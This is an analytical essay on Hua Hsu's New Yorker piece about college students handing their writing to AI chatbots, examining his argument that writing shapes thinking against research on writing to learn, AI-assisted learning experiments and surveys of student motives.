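# Hua Hsu on AI, writing as thinking and the purpose of college

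## The essay and its argument

Hua Hsu is a professor of literature at Bard College, a small liberal arts college, and a staff writer at The New Yorker. His book *Stay True*, about a college friendship, won the 2023 Pulitzer Prize for memoir. On the Longform podcast, he described it as a sort of origin story for his obsession with writing. On June 30, 2025, The New Yorker published his essay "What Happens After A.I. Destroys College Writing?" The essay is about how college students use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce fluent prose on request, and what becomes of an education that has long relied on the written paper.

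The piece ran in the print issue of July 7 and 14 under a different title, "The End of the Essay." Hsu based it on interviews with students about what they give to AI and with teachers about how they have responded. The teachers include Siva Vaidhyanathan, a media scholar at the University of Virginia who was returning to blue books (booklets for handwritten exam answers, completed under supervision), and Dan Melzer, who directs first-year writing at the University of California, Davis, and prefers to teach writing as a process. Hsu also drew on published research, but Steven Krause, who teaches writing at Eastern Michigan University, wished in *Hua Hsu's "New Yorker" Essay on AI is a Good Reading Assignment* that Hsu had cited it. Krause thought he might have his own students track down the studies.

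Hsu's interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and he told the radio host Brian Lehrer on WNYC's *What Students Lose When ChatGPT Writes Their Essays* that he knew of no firm statistics. After months of talking to students, his impression was that all of them used AI in some way, a few only for research or to speed up routine work, and that nothing was slowing its spread. The essay also drew interest well outside literature departments. Columbia University's *What Happens After A.I. Destroys College Writing?* (2025) describes a live dramatic reading of it that the Columbia Journalism School staged in November 2025 to open a discussion of AI in the classroom.

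### Alex, Eugene and the two papers

Hsu begins with two New York University students he calls Alex and Eugene, who are both interested in business and accounting. They use AI all the time, for essays, emails and even application materials. Hsu told Lehrer that he liked them, found them smart and charming, and was somewhat amused by readers' reactions to them. He saw them as typical college students who knew roughly what they wanted to do and had put real effort into getting out of everything else.

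Alex saw art history as one of the things to get out of the way. Hsu describes him as a fairly artistic person who once thought of making art, then settled on accounting as more practical. Alex decided that the course did not interest him much and worked out how to have Claude and ChatGPT do most of the work, "maybe 90%" by Hsu's estimate. He told Hsu that he had retained very little.

Both students seem to have known they were breaking the rules. Lehrer quoted Alex on air as granting that it was cheating, though perhaps of a more complicated kind than paying someone to write the paper. Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, quotes a student who said of a friend's AI-written art-history essay, "It's cheating, but I don't think it's, like, *cheating*." The student added that the friend was only meeting a requirement and had no plans to become a scholar. The essay's subject suggests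 that this is Eugene talking about Alex. Hsu's view is similar but a little sterner. He told Lehrer that plagiarism used to mean buying a paper or pasting in someone else's paragraphs, but with AI there is often no original to steal from. Students who grew up with Google and the grammar checker Grammarly tend to see ChatGPT as more of the same. Hsu still thought that using it involved a good deal of dishonesty, and that students felt this too, but not strongly enough to stop.

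We cannot tell from Alex's case whether AI made him forget his art history. The 90% figure is Hsu's guess, and Alex did not care about the course. Students have never retained much from courses they do not care about. Lehrer said on air that he might well have used AI to get through zoology, and Hsu admitted that plenty of the college work he had not wanted to do "didn't really yield magic" either. The case does show that the way Alex used AI left him little chance of becoming interested in the paintings. A bored student in the 1990s who wanted to pass honestly still had to spend a few hours looking at them and finding something to say, and might have become interested while doing so.

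Two of Alex's papers make the point more sharply because a teacher graded them. He used Claude to write them, and they earned an A-minus and a B-plus. "I couldn't tell you the thesis for either paper," he reported, and typed out a laugh. The blogger mleddy (2025), in *AI and college writing*, used the case to illustrate where students may end up if they let AI do their thinking. A thesis is a paper's main claim, which its writer can hardly avoid knowing, so being unable to state it is worse than forgetting a date or a source. Hsu needs to show only that a student can get a good grade without knowing what the paper argues, and one student with two papers is enough for that.

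The essay also describes less extreme uses of AI. Krause notes that one of Hsu's students used it much like a search engine, and that others used it as a study aid in ways Krause tries to teach in his own classes.

### The argument in five steps

Students have always skipped work, and a collection of stories about skipped work would not amount to much of an argument. What gives Hsu's stories their force is a view of what writing is for. Laid out in order, with a note on how much of each step is in Hsu's own words, the argument runs like this:

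1. The way we write shapes our thinking. (Stated: the sentence is Hsu's, from the essay.)
2. A student who hands the writing over to AI misses that effect. (Inferred, though Hsu comes near it when he says that a process natural to college "is being short circuited.")
3. Schooling that revolves around grades gives students a reason to hand the writing over. (Partly stated: Hsu says that relentless assessment hides from young people what school is for. The link from there to AI is an inference.)
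4. The humanities depend on results of difficult work that nobody planned. (Stated, in the essay and again on the radio.)
5. So a student's learning can drain away while the grades stay high. (Inferred: this is where the other steps lead, and the two papers are an instance of it.)

The first step of the argument, that writing shapes thinking, applies to far more than college essays. Bard College's *Hua Hsu in the New Yorker* quotes the sentence with the passage around it, which is hardly about college. Hsu allows that the fate of the midterm essay may be a "quaint worry" next to what AI could do to jobs or the environment. He then asks whether ordinary people have ever depended on writing as much as they do now, and lists emails, texts, social media posts, angry comments and chats with customer service. The claim about thinking covers all of these, which makes it more important, since Alex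 and Eugene hand over their emails as well as their essays. But if every kind of writing shapes thought, a student who sends two hundred texts a day already gets plenty of practice, and Hsu needs some reason to think that a paper on Shakespeare does something the texts do not. The obvious candidate is the paper's difficulty, which is where the fourth step comes in. Whether research on writing and learning supports him is a separate question.

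Even if writing shapes our thinking, it doesn't follow that a student who uses a chatbot misses that effect. Someone who prompts a chatbot, reads the result, complains about it and asks for another version is also writing in a way, and by Hsu's own principle that should shape thought too. Hsu had asked undergraduates how they would feel if a ChatGPT paper got a lower grade than they thought they deserved, and many seemed less attached to their work than he had been to his. He told Lehrer he suspected that they view themselves as project managers or collaborators. His argument therefore also requires that managing a paper exercises the mind less than composing it, or exercises something other than what the course was meant to train. That seems very plausible for Alex, who could not name the thesis of either paper. It is much less clear for a student who drafts a paper alone and then argues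 with a chatbot about the second paragraph.

A comparison made twice in response to the essay shows the missing assumption. One of Lehrer's listeners wrote that using AI for schoolwork was like taking a forklift to the gym, where nobody needs the weights moved. The blogger mleddy quoted the science fiction writer Ted Chiang making the same point. The comparison explains why a perfect AI essay is no use to the student who submits it. But a forklift driver does none of the lifting, so the comparison fits Alex's art history, or nine tenths of it, and fits less well when students do more of the work themselves.

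The third step of the argument moves from what writing does to what students want, and it is needed to explain why they would let a machine think for them. Hsu argues that many have learned to work for grades. Students who came to college for the thinking would rarely want a machine to do it. Some told him they were surprised to find that college finally gave them room for deep thought, because until then they had just been trying to get the grades to get in. Hsu remarked in 2025 that AI products did not seem to be as good as their makers claimed, and he worried about invented sources, but the argument does not depend on these flaws. A flawless chatbot would strengthen it, because better machine-written papers would be more tempting to students who only want an A.

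The part of the argument about the humanities explains why the loss is so large. If an art history course only taught a fixed list of facts, Alex could learn them later from a good book. In the passage that Longreads quotes, Hsu says that education in the humanities rests on a belief that an idea mentioned in passing may stay with a student and develop years later. On the radio he spoke of the chance that a student doing something difficult would "almost accidentally learn something." Nobody can put such learning on a syllabus or grade it, and a student deciding what to skip cannot know that it might have happened. The claim is also hard to test, and a skeptic may reasonably doubt that such unplanned, delayed benefits were ever common.

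Hsu concludes only that students can get good grades while learning nothing, and his cases support this. He does not claim that this is true of most students with good grades, and his cases would not support that claim.

### How far Hsu takes it

Lehrer asked him whether this was a moral panic, with the fear greater than the problem itself. Hsu answered that the panic was justified "to some degree," and later said that it was also, to some degree, just a moral panic. The two answers are compatible because they concern different fears. Hsu believes that college used to put students through a certain process whether they liked it or not, and that the chances for surprise within that process are disappearing. He does not believe that students are lazier or think less than they used to, and he recalled enough of his own time in college to be wary of making that claim.

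Hsu also thought people should worry more about the use of AI in general than about its use by students, though he said readers over forty or fifty might be horrified by what students do. Colleges that had been trying to ban the tools a year earlier were now signing partnerships with the companies that sell them, which left students in a strange position. He thought a society that reorganized itself around reliance on such tools would be in danger, which he called "a far bigger problem than just at school." Part of his reason was that AI lets people of any age feel like experts, and that they find the feeling hard to unlearn.

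Hsu's evidence of damage comes mostly from other people's students, and he acknowledges that his own classroom is an unusual place to judge from. In a line that Krause quotes, he writes that a Bard student is more likely to turn in a major paper a year late than to cheat on it. He told Lehrer that small classes let him have the difficult conversations that a lecturer with 500 or 700 students cannot.

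Hsu makes his largest concession in a passage about navigation. He found that people over forty tended to compare AI to G.P.S., which has weakened our sense of where things are. London cabdrivers, who had to learn the city's streets by heart, developed an enlarged posterior hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and spatial awareness. But Hsu concedes that most people would probably take the faster trip over the better memory. He treats this offloading, in which a tool does mental work that a person would otherwise do, as a trade that is sometimes worth making. He asks what we ought to preserve, whether AI might help students learn faster, and even whether it might have come to "revolutionize" education rather than destroy it.

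The idea that AI helps students learn faster drew a blunt reply from mleddy, who argued that a student who has AI generate an outline or an essay has only sped up the making of something to hand in. The objection is sound, and it shows where the comparison with G.P.S. fails. A cab passenger wants to reach the airport, whereas a teacher wants another paper on Shakespeare only as a sign that the student did the thinking needed to write it. The objection doesn't rule out that a student who asks a chatbot to explain a hard passage and then writes the paper unaided may be learning faster.

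Hsu makes so many concessions that his essay may not be a case against AI at all. In *Hua Hsu, "The End of the Essay"*, an annotation for a course on writing and AI, Krause reads him as arguing neither for AI nor against it, while suggesting that higher education needs to reform. Krause thinks both of the essay's titles mislead, because Hsu does not expect AI to end or destroy writing. The online headline had made Krause "ready to hate" the piece, but he found an account of anxious students and teachers that did not treat the students as constant cheaters or the teachers as hopelessly out of touch. He proposed a duller title, to the effect that AI is changing and complicating both college writing and learning itself.

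Krause is surely right about the titles. His "neither for nor against" also accurately describes Hsu's attitude to the technology, but it understates the argument. Hsu appears to think that AI has its uses and that the students aren't to blame, but that a person who never does the writing still loses something that grades don't measure. The magazine's subtitle went further and presented the end of the English paper as an opportunity to reexamine what higher education is for. mleddy was disappointed to find many anecdotes and not much reexamination.

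## Writing as a way of thinking

Hsu writes, "The way we write shapes our thinking." This is a claim about how people write. If it is true, someone who starts composing with a chatbot will start to think differently, for better or worse, even if they write as many pages as before. The claim is easy to confuse with a stronger one, that people learn to think only by writing, and with a milder one, that writing is one effective way of learning to think.

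Hsu's sentence leaves out an assumption he needs, which is that students who have AI write their papers don't get the same practice in thinking elsewhere. He doesn't need to claim that only writing teaches thinking. Suppose that writing a paper on Shakespeare trains a student to reason. If she also spends the term arguing about the plays in a seminar, she may get the same training there and lose little by having Claude write the paper. The assumption is safe for Alex, who had AI do most of his art history course, but less safe for students in classes as small as Hsu's own.

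### How a paper can change its writer's mind

A student writing five pages on why Hamlet takes so long to kill his uncle might start with a feeling that Hamlet is a coward. Writing this down as a claim makes it harder to hold, because cowards avoid danger and she now has to name the danger. She puts her evidence in order, beginning with the scene where Hamlet finds Claudius alone at prayer and leaves him alive. In the next scene, Hamlet stabs through a curtain without checking who is behind it and kills Polonius, which doesn't look like cowardice. In conversation she might never have got as far as Polonius, but in the essay she has to account for him. So she changes her claim to one she didn't believe when she started, that Hamlet can act when he has no time to think.

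The student has to commit to a claim, arrange reasons for it, notice where they fail and revise, but she doesn't have to do this by hand. A well-known model by the researchers Linda Flower and John Hayes divides the work in a similar way. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Reactive Writers*: a writer proposes ideas, translates them into language, transcribes the language onto the page and evaluates the result. The model is useful here because a chatbot can take over any of these jobs and leave the others to the writer.

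Many people who write for a living recognize the description of writing as a way of thinking. The biologist Jerry Coyne (2026), in a blog post titled *Tuesday*, reports that when he tries to explain something, he sometimes finds he is not clear about it himself. But people who write for a living are a poor sample, because most of those for whom writing got in the way of thought chose other work.

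### What the research on writing to learn found

Researchers have tested "writing to learn", the use of writing to understand a subject rather than to become a better writer. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments and quasi-experiments with students in grades 1 to 12 and found that writing about the material raised learning by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. *Learning through writing* (2023), a summary for teachers by Clearing House Unterricht, a group at the Technical University of Munich, reports that the studies covered 6,235 students and gives a plausible range of 0.20 to 0.41 for the average effect. According to the summary, about 61% of the students who wrote did better than the average student in the comparison groups.

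This effect is modest but solid, and extra teaching time or different content can't explain it, because Graham and colleagues excluded studies in which the writing group had either. The effect was a little higher, at 0.42, for argument, the type of writing closest to a college paper, though Clearing House Unterricht lists only seven studies of it and a wide margin of error.

The evidence has large gaps for Hsu's purposes. The students were children and teenagers, and 85% of the studies were in science or mathematics. None was about reading a novel or looking at a painting. The comparison groups mostly did no writing to learn, so the result doesn't show whether an hour of writing works better than an hour of good discussion. A project that the US Institute of Education Sciences (IES) is funding until June 2027 may produce similar figures for college. IES's *Meta-analysis of College Writing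 Interventions on Writing and Learning Outcomes* (2024) describes a plan to combine some 200 to 300 studies of college writing, with separate results for how well students write and what they learn about the subject.

### Experiments on writing with AI

Since AI can improve a paper without teaching its writer anything, an experiment has to take the tool away and test the person.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of writing with ChatGPT, had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Each person used the same method for three sessions. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session and switched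 methods. Those from the ChatGPT group now wrote without tools and showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands.

The finding about quotation resembles Alex's case, but Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculated that a study of this design needed about 159 participants. They also pointed out that weaker connectivity could reflect shifting attention or low motivation, and that reciting a sentence from one's essay is not the same as understanding the subject. Kosmyna's team had asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but did not report the answers. The team calls the work preliminary on the project page for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. It is reasonable to draw the unsurprising conclusion that people remember less of a text they didn't compose.

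A better experiment, at Middlebury College in Vermont, had a more surprising result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar technical topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They chose at random who could use AI. All the students then took a test without help. About a week later, without warning, they took another test and wrote a second essay, again without help.

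Students with access to AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others on the immediate test and 0.21 higher a week later. Their unaided second essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations, though both later results are less certain than the first. They spent a smaller share of their time writing than the other students did, and a larger share reading and searching. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that learning falls whenever writing time does.

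How students used the AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of the AI users worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them. Most of the rest did both. Graders rated the first essays of that 9% 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when no one had AI, the same students' essays were rated 0.14 standard deviations below. This suggests that the AI improved their first essays but not their ability to write. However, that 9% was only six or seven people, who chose to use AI that way and may have differed from the others to begin with.

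The experiment also held study time fixed, which college does not. Alex used Claude to spend less time on art history. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge this and warn against concluding that wide use of AI will raise learning overall. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI use mostly harmed the exam scores of those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as everyone else did just as well. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematics practice. After ChatGPT's release, unsupervised students worked faster through the kinds of problem it could solve, and later remembered less when supervised. This comparison is closer to students' everyday lives, though it is not an experiment.

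AI can also teach people to write. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning not cheating* that people who practiced writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who practiced alone, even though they put in less effort. In a second experiment, those who practiced with the tool did no better than people who had only looked at an AI-written letter, so they seem to have learned from seeing a good example. This is encouraging for cover letters, which follow a pattern people can copy, but we can conclude little from it about the Hamlet paper, where the student has to find out what she thinks.

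The most direct evidence for Hsu's sentence comes from *Reactive Writers*. Bhat and colleagues studied people writing short opinion pieces about social media with an assistant that suggested the next words whenever they paused. The researchers had set up the assistant to favor one side. They interviewed 19 writers while reviewing replays of their sessions, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers felt fully in control throughout, but they often began judging suggestions before they had finished forming their own ideas, and then built on what the assistant had offered. Topics in the suggestions were more likely to appear in the final piece, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that writers had simply accepted.

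The assistant was deliberately biased, and autocomplete is not the same as asking a chatbot for a draft. Still, changing how people wrote changed what they thought, which is relevant to Hsu's guess that students see themselves as project managers. Managing a paper is mostly evaluating, which a person can do without having to come up with a claim.

### Joe Cruz's case against writing

In September 2026 Joe Cruz, who chairs the philosophy department at Williams College, asked in The New York Times what would follow if writing were not central to thinking. He wrote that most professors he knows believe students learn to think only by writing. He called the evidence for treating writing as the highest training of thought "thin at best" and traced the idea to a teaching movement of the 1970s. He also cited Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates complains that written words cannot answer questions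 or defend themselves. (This complaint does not apply to chatbots, which can answer questions.) Cruz thinks colleges favor papers partly because they are convenient, since a professor can set them aside, reread them and cite them if a student disputes a grade.

As an alternative, Cruz had let his students use AI on their final essays, within written guidelines, and then given each a 45-minute oral exam. In the passages Coyne quotes, Cruz reports that every student understood the ideas too well for him to suspect that AI had written the paper in any objectionable way. At least half were clearer and more reflective in person than in writing.

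Steven Krause liked Hsu's essay but not Cruz's. In *I’m a College Professor Too; I’ll Take Joe Cruz’s Bait*, he asks who ever said that writing was the only way to teach thinking. He also thinks that Cruz assigns writing without teaching it. Krause's own students discuss drafts, respond to one another and revise, which he considers much closer to Socratic conversation than a 45-minute exam is, since Socrates isn't quizzing Phaedrus. Krause also found that Cruz had agreed in the newspaper's comments that writing was "no small thing" and said he had only meant that there were other paths alongside it, which leaves little disagreement between the two men.

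In *Does writing really help us think?*, Pedro De Bruyckere (2026), who blogs about education research, responds to the claim that the evidence is "thin at best" by citing the 56 studies that Graham and colleagues combined. He thinks Cruz conflates the claims that writing supports learning, that it supports thinking and that a text is a good way to judge someone's thinking. De Bruyckere sees considerable support for the first two and growing problems with the third. He may slightly overstate the support for the second, since the 56 studies tested whether students could recall, understand and apply school material. He acknowledges that the studies do not prove writing is better than speaking, so they do not refute Cruz on that point.

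Cruz's exams are weaker evidence than he thinks. He had no comparison group that wrote without AI, and students who expect 45 minutes of questions about a paper have a good reason to understand it, so they may have learned because of the exam. If half the class was better aloud, Julia Morgan McKenzie (2026), who directs the writing center at Cruz's college, asks in *Who Is Left Out if We Stop Writing?* which students those were. She never spoke in her first college seminar on Plato, and her professor knew what she thought only from her papers.

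Hsu's argument still holds, because Cruz disputes the claim that writing is the only way to practice thinking. Cruz shows what other kinds of practice might look like, and they take a lot of work, so his argument doesn't support a college that drops the paper and puts nothing in its place.

### Four students

Four hypothetical students each have to hand in the Hamlet paper, and the first dictates hers. She still has to find a claim and deal with Polonius, and has given up only the typing. Kelly Webb-Davies, in *The Toxic Simplicity of "Writing is Thinking"*, describes working this way because of problems with working memory. Putting ideas into text used to stop her thinking, and dictating with the help of AI lets her keep thinking. She suggests that people who say "writing is thinking" should add "for me." She would be a counterexample to Hsu's sentence if it were about putting marks on a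 page, but it makes more sense as a sentence about composing, which she still does.

Another student has dysgraphia, a disability that affects writing, and uses AI to turn his notes into sentences. During Hsu's WNYC interview, a listener with dysgraphia texted that earlier teachers had graded grammar instead of knowledge, and that AI had finally made it possible to show that knowledge. Such a student leaves the translating to AI but still does the proposing and evaluating himself. Choosing between "because" and "although" does take some thought, and the autocomplete study suggests that an AI-written sentence can introduce an idea its user never had, so he needs to check that each sentence matches what he meant. If he does, he seems to lose very little of what the course was for.

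The hardest student to judge is the one who argues her whole case aloud with a friend, then has AI draft the paper. She has a claim and has defended it, so Cruz would probably pass her. But if she and her friend never discussed Polonius, a capable model will add a smooth paragraph that solves the problem he raises, and she may never learn that her argument had a hole. She can recover much of the thinking she missed if she reads the draft closely and challenges it.

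The last student submits a generated paper without reading it, which is effectively what Alex did. The student gets no practice, and this is clear without any theory of writing.

These students differ less than they seem to, because one kind of AI use can turn into another. In Public Seminar, the historian Claire Potter quotes an account of this by Meghan O'Rourke, who edits The Yale Review and teaches writing at Yale. A student asks a chatbot to summarize a reading, then, tentatively, to help outline an essay on Nietzsche. The chatbot supplies the outline and offers to add passages and transitions, or to draft the opening. From then on, O'Rourke observes, the student has to "actively resist the offer of help." The student in this account never decides to cheat. The Middlebury logs suggest the same drift. 29% of the students with access to AI had it draft text, but only 17% reported doing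 so. Some may have been embarrassed to report it, and some may not have noticed they were doing it.

### G.P.S. and the speed of learning

The Middlebury experiment also partly answers Hsu's question of whether AI gets students to their destinations faster. In one sense it does, because students who could ask for explanations learned more in the same 35 minutes. But the result doesn't address mleddy's complaint about generated outlines and essays, or the warning that people who let AI think for them may arrive somewhere they hadn't anticipated and not recognize it. The writers with the biased assistant came close to this. It is a worse problem than G.P.S. has, because drivers using G.P.S. still choose their destination.

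Hsu's cabdrivers had learned London by heart before anyone offered them a navigation screen, and a driver who starts using one after twenty years still knows the city. O'Rourke, similarly, already knows how to write. She lets AI handle the logistics of her emails and finds that it leaves her wanting to write more. Ted Chiang's forklift would do no harm to someone who is already fit and has furniture to move. Students, however, are still learning to write. Contractor and Reyes mention a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones, as one would expect if the tool helps people who already know what a good draft looks like.

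The Middlebury students had GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, but a better essay from a newer model would not have taught the six or seven who delegated theirs any more about carbon capture. In the model that Contractor and Reyes use to explain their results, students hand over an essay when the machine's version is good enough compared with their own, and the more they value what they would learn, the better that version has to be. Better AI should therefore lead students to delegate more, but it may also be a better tutor, which would help them learn. Which effect is larger will depend a good deal on what students think college is for.

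## Education as a transaction and what the humanities lose

Anne Lovering Rounds teaches English at a community college where every student has to take a course called Literature and Composition. Suppose a student there who plans to become a nurse has to write five pages on *Macbeth*.

A student who has Claude write her paper may see education as a transaction, an exchange of completed work for grades and a degree. Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, explains in AACSB's *The Prevailing Mindset for College Students Today* (2022) that people in a transaction do something chiefly for the reward they expect, not for its intrinsic value. On this view, the purpose of the paper is the grade, so if Claude's paper gets an A, she has saved an evening without losing anything. Her degree may become a less reliable credential, since employers can no longer infer from it that she can write, but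 that mostly harms the employers.

Humanistic learning is study meant to form a person's judgment and outlook, beyond any skill or credential it yields. On this view, a student writes a paper for what she learns by writing it. To write about Macbeth, for example, she has to decide whether he would have killed the king without his wife's urging, and therefore how responsible people are for what they do under pressure. If Claude writes the paper, she misses that thinking, and getting an A doesn't make up for it.

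Assigning papers may not be the best way to teach literature. Rounds (2026) argues in *What Can One English Course Actually Teach?* that reading literature needn't come with a "writing tax", and that it is unreasonable to expect beginners to write expertly about texts that are new to them. She would happily spend the term on rhythm, meter and the source of "Out, damned spot." But her students would still have to do something difficult with the play, and those who only want the grade would still try to avoid that work.

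### Learning to work for grades

Hsu thinks students arrive at college already used to treating education as a transaction. He told WNYC that young people today are "assessed relentlessly" compared with when he was growing up in the 1980s and '90s. He said this makes it harder for them to see that they are in school to do difficult things, take risks and live in doubt. Some do find room for deep thought at college, but he thinks rethinking the purpose of education at 18 or 19 is much harder than learning it young. He also writes, in a line Krause quotes, that students now view college "as consumers", in ways that would never have occurred to him at their age.

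This would explain why the students Hsu met seemed so unattached to their papers. A student who acts as a project manager and has AI write the paper may be annoyed by a B-plus, but has no reason to take it personally.

Professors can treat papers as a transaction too. A caller named Sarah told Hsu that she had gone back to college for a second degree and done all her own work. Near the end, she realized that many of her professors were grading her papers with AI. In one paper, the AI had marked a deliberate juxtaposition as a disjointed phrase. She sometimes had 50 or more assignments a week, and writing them felt like busywork if nobody was going to read them. She had wanted real criticism of her work, but her professors' use of AI left her just wanting to graduate, so she didn't confront the one who had graded that paper.

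It is unclear how common this is. The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* reports on a survey across 35 countries, but the 77% are faculty who use AI to help them teach, which can mean many things besides grading.

Hsu's former colleague Barry Lam, a philosopher in California, playfully warns his students that if he senses that a certain share of them are using AI, he will grade their papers with it too. This should worry only the students who want him to read their work, since those who just want an A might prefer AI grading. Hsu relies on a similar wish to be read when he tells his own students, in a passage quoted by Longreads, that nobody will ever again have to read something they write, so they might as well tell him what they actually think.

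### People, not a workforce

On the radio, a Brooklyn high school teacher named Rafiq described his students as future citizens, and Hsu was pleased that he hadn't called them future workers or consumers. Hsu said the point of education is "to produce people", not necessarily a workforce, and by people he meant adults who understand their role in a community. In the essay he adds that "risk, doubt, and failure" make us human.

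The *Macbeth* paper offers all of these on a small scale. The student commits herself to a reading that may be wrong, and someone who knows the play better may tell her so. She may also pick up an idea that means nothing to her until years later, as Hsu hopes humanities students will. But if she needs high grades to keep a scholarship, she can't risk much failure in a required course. Relentless assessment therefore both distracts students from humanistic learning and punishes them for taking the risks Hsu wants them to take.

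The blogger mleddy complained that the essay hardly reexamines the purpose of higher education, which seems fair. Hsu states an ideal that most colleges would gladly endorse, but he doesn't defend it against a student like Alex, who has presumably heard it before and would rather focus on accounting. He also doesn't say how much of an expensive degree should go toward forming people. Still, mleddy needs the same ideal, because faster production of work to hand in is only a problem if college has another purpose.

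### What students wanted before ChatGPT

If schooling gave students a reason to hand their writing over to chatbots, many of them should have been working for grades before chatbots existed. *Mission Possible* (Fischman and Gardner, 2022) describes a large study that Gardner ran with his Harvard colleague Wendy Fischman. It included interviews with more than 2,000 people at ten American colleges, among them 500 incoming and 500 graduating students. The interviews took place between 2013 and 2018, years before ChatGPT.

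The study found that 45% of students saw college as transactional, a way to get a degree and build a résumé. Another 36% were exploratory and wanted to try new subjects and activities. Only 16% were transformational and expected to question their own beliefs and perhaps change. The remaining 3% were "inertial" and had little idea why they were there, according to *The Real World of College* (Handel, 2023), a review of the book that came out of the study.

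Much like Hsu, Fischman (2023) blames high schools for concentrating on getting students into college in *Changing the Narrative About the Purpose of Higher Education*. She describes a graduate who had taken 11 advanced placement courses and loved German, but majored in science because it led more obviously to a job. Nearly half of both first-year and graduating students had a transactional attitude to college, which suggests that college doesn't often change it. In LearningWell's *“The Real World of College,” Continued*, Fischman adds that students used "academic rigor" to mean getting As, not doing harder work.

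This fits Hsu's account, but it doesn't show that students have become more transactional since he was young. Hess points out in *A Research-Based Case For Transforming College* that the book presents no trends. The 45% figure might have been the same in 1985. The categories also make students sound more single-minded than they are. When asked why people should go to college, students gave equal weight to getting a job and learning about different perspectives.

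Fischman and Gardner also report that transactional students make less intellectual progress. They scored each student from 1 to 3 on the ability to "attend, analyze, reflect, connect, and communicate," and transactional students tended to score lower. Hess objects that the scores came from the same interviews about college. Students who talk about college mainly as a route to a job may score low for that reason, regardless of what they have learned.

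### Why students say they use AI

Students could have a transactional view of college and still use AI for other reasons. In October 2025, Gallup surveyed 3,801 American students working toward associate or bachelor's degrees. According to Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, nearly nine in ten of those who used AI at least monthly said understanding complex material was an important reason they used it. They cited saving time and getting better grades almost as often. The survey also found that 36% of students said they used AI daily or weekly to write papers.

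British students gave a similar mixture of reasons. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report that 47% of 1,054 undergraduates were drawn to AI by the prospect of better work and 45% by saving time. Only 19% said they learned more with it. "Better work" is ambiguous, because a student might mean a better understanding of *Macbeth* or a better-looking paper. The share who had put AI-written text directly into assessed work was small but had grown from 3% in 2024 to 12%.

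Some evidence doesn't fit easily with the idea in Hsu's account that students use AI mainly to get grades. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) surveyed Middlebury students before running their experiment there, and found that 69% thought AI improved their understanding of course material, while only 38% thought it improved their grades. On the other hand, only 54% of literature majors used AI for academic work, compared with 87% of natural science majors. Students who choose literature may care more about doing their own reading and writing, though Contractor and Reyes think fields probably differ because AI is more useful for some fields' tasks than others.

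Students can also care about learning and still take shortcuts with AI. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) describes introductory programming students who were interested in the subject and believed in making an effort, but whose concern for grades and finishing the task led them toward quick uses of AI. Republic World's *Students See AI as Helpful but Fear It Weakens Thinking Skills* reports that when Inside Higher Ed asked undergraduates why some students misuse AI, the most common answer was pressure to perform.

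Students who don't care about school differ from those who care only about grades. *How Motivation Relates to Generative AI Use* (2026), a survey of Mexican high school students, found that disengaged students copied math answers from AI more than others did, but used AI least for most writing tasks. Perhaps some of them weren't doing much writing at all, since a student who doesn't care about the grade has little reason to do the assignment, even with a chatbot.

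Hsu should therefore worry most about students who badly want the A and not much else. Before AI, they had to do at least some thinking to get it. In the model Contractor and Reyes use to explain their experiment, writing produces both knowledge and an essay, so students who only want a good essay still learn something by writing it. Once AI can write the essay, their own work no longer makes it better, and they lose that reason to work. So the third step of Hsu's argument doesn't require students to have changed, as long as many were already working for grades when AI let them get those grades without the work.

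### What Bard's students told one another

Hsu has more faith in his own students and thinks they are unlikely to take "a dishonorable shortcut." In spring 2025, 17 Bard undergraduates interviewed 34 fellow students about AI, and Bard College (2026) published their findings.

Some of it supports him. A film major used his word, calling AI use in classes "slightly dishonorable." A first-year student whose high school classmates had all used AI said that seeing fewer people use it at Bard discouraged her from using it too. When a music major thought of using ChatGPT, his friends told him to do the work himself.

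But the same music major said he turned to AI for ideas when an assignment didn't interest him, even though he had time to do it alone. His reason differs from the lack of time that many of the students cited, which could affect someone who loves *Macbeth* as much as someone who hates it. Others also said they used AI less in courses they cared about. One student, imagining an art requirement with "15 million pages on Cubism" to read, said ChatGPT might be the answer, which is close to what Alex decided about art history. The same student called universities "so much of a business" and doubted that people had ever come for more than a career.

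Another student said that when she had no time or inspiration she sometimes let AI "do the whole thing" and then edited the result, and that she would never tell a professor she was using it. If many students feel as she does, Hsu would have trouble knowing how many shortcuts his students take. The interviewers were students themselves, so they may have heard things that he wouldn't. But they spoke only to 34 people who were available and willing, and the report warns against generalizing from them. Although the interviews can't establish whether Bard's students are more honest than others, they show that some students at a small college where people talk about honor still give AI the work that bores them.

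### Whether colleges did this to themselves

The historian Claire Potter thinks colleges have taught students to see writing as a product. She writes in Public Seminar that professors assign papers with a page length, a citation style and a rubric, and that most courses are now building blocks toward majors and requirements. Professors say they assign writing because writing is thinking, but she considers this only partly true, since students know that writing also lets someone grade them. She argues that if professors didn't think of writing as a product, they wouldn't believe there could be a fake version of it.

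Her last point doesn't follow. A piano teacher who asks for a practice log would call an invented log fake, even though she has no use for the log itself. Professors can likewise want students to think and need the paper as evidence that they did.

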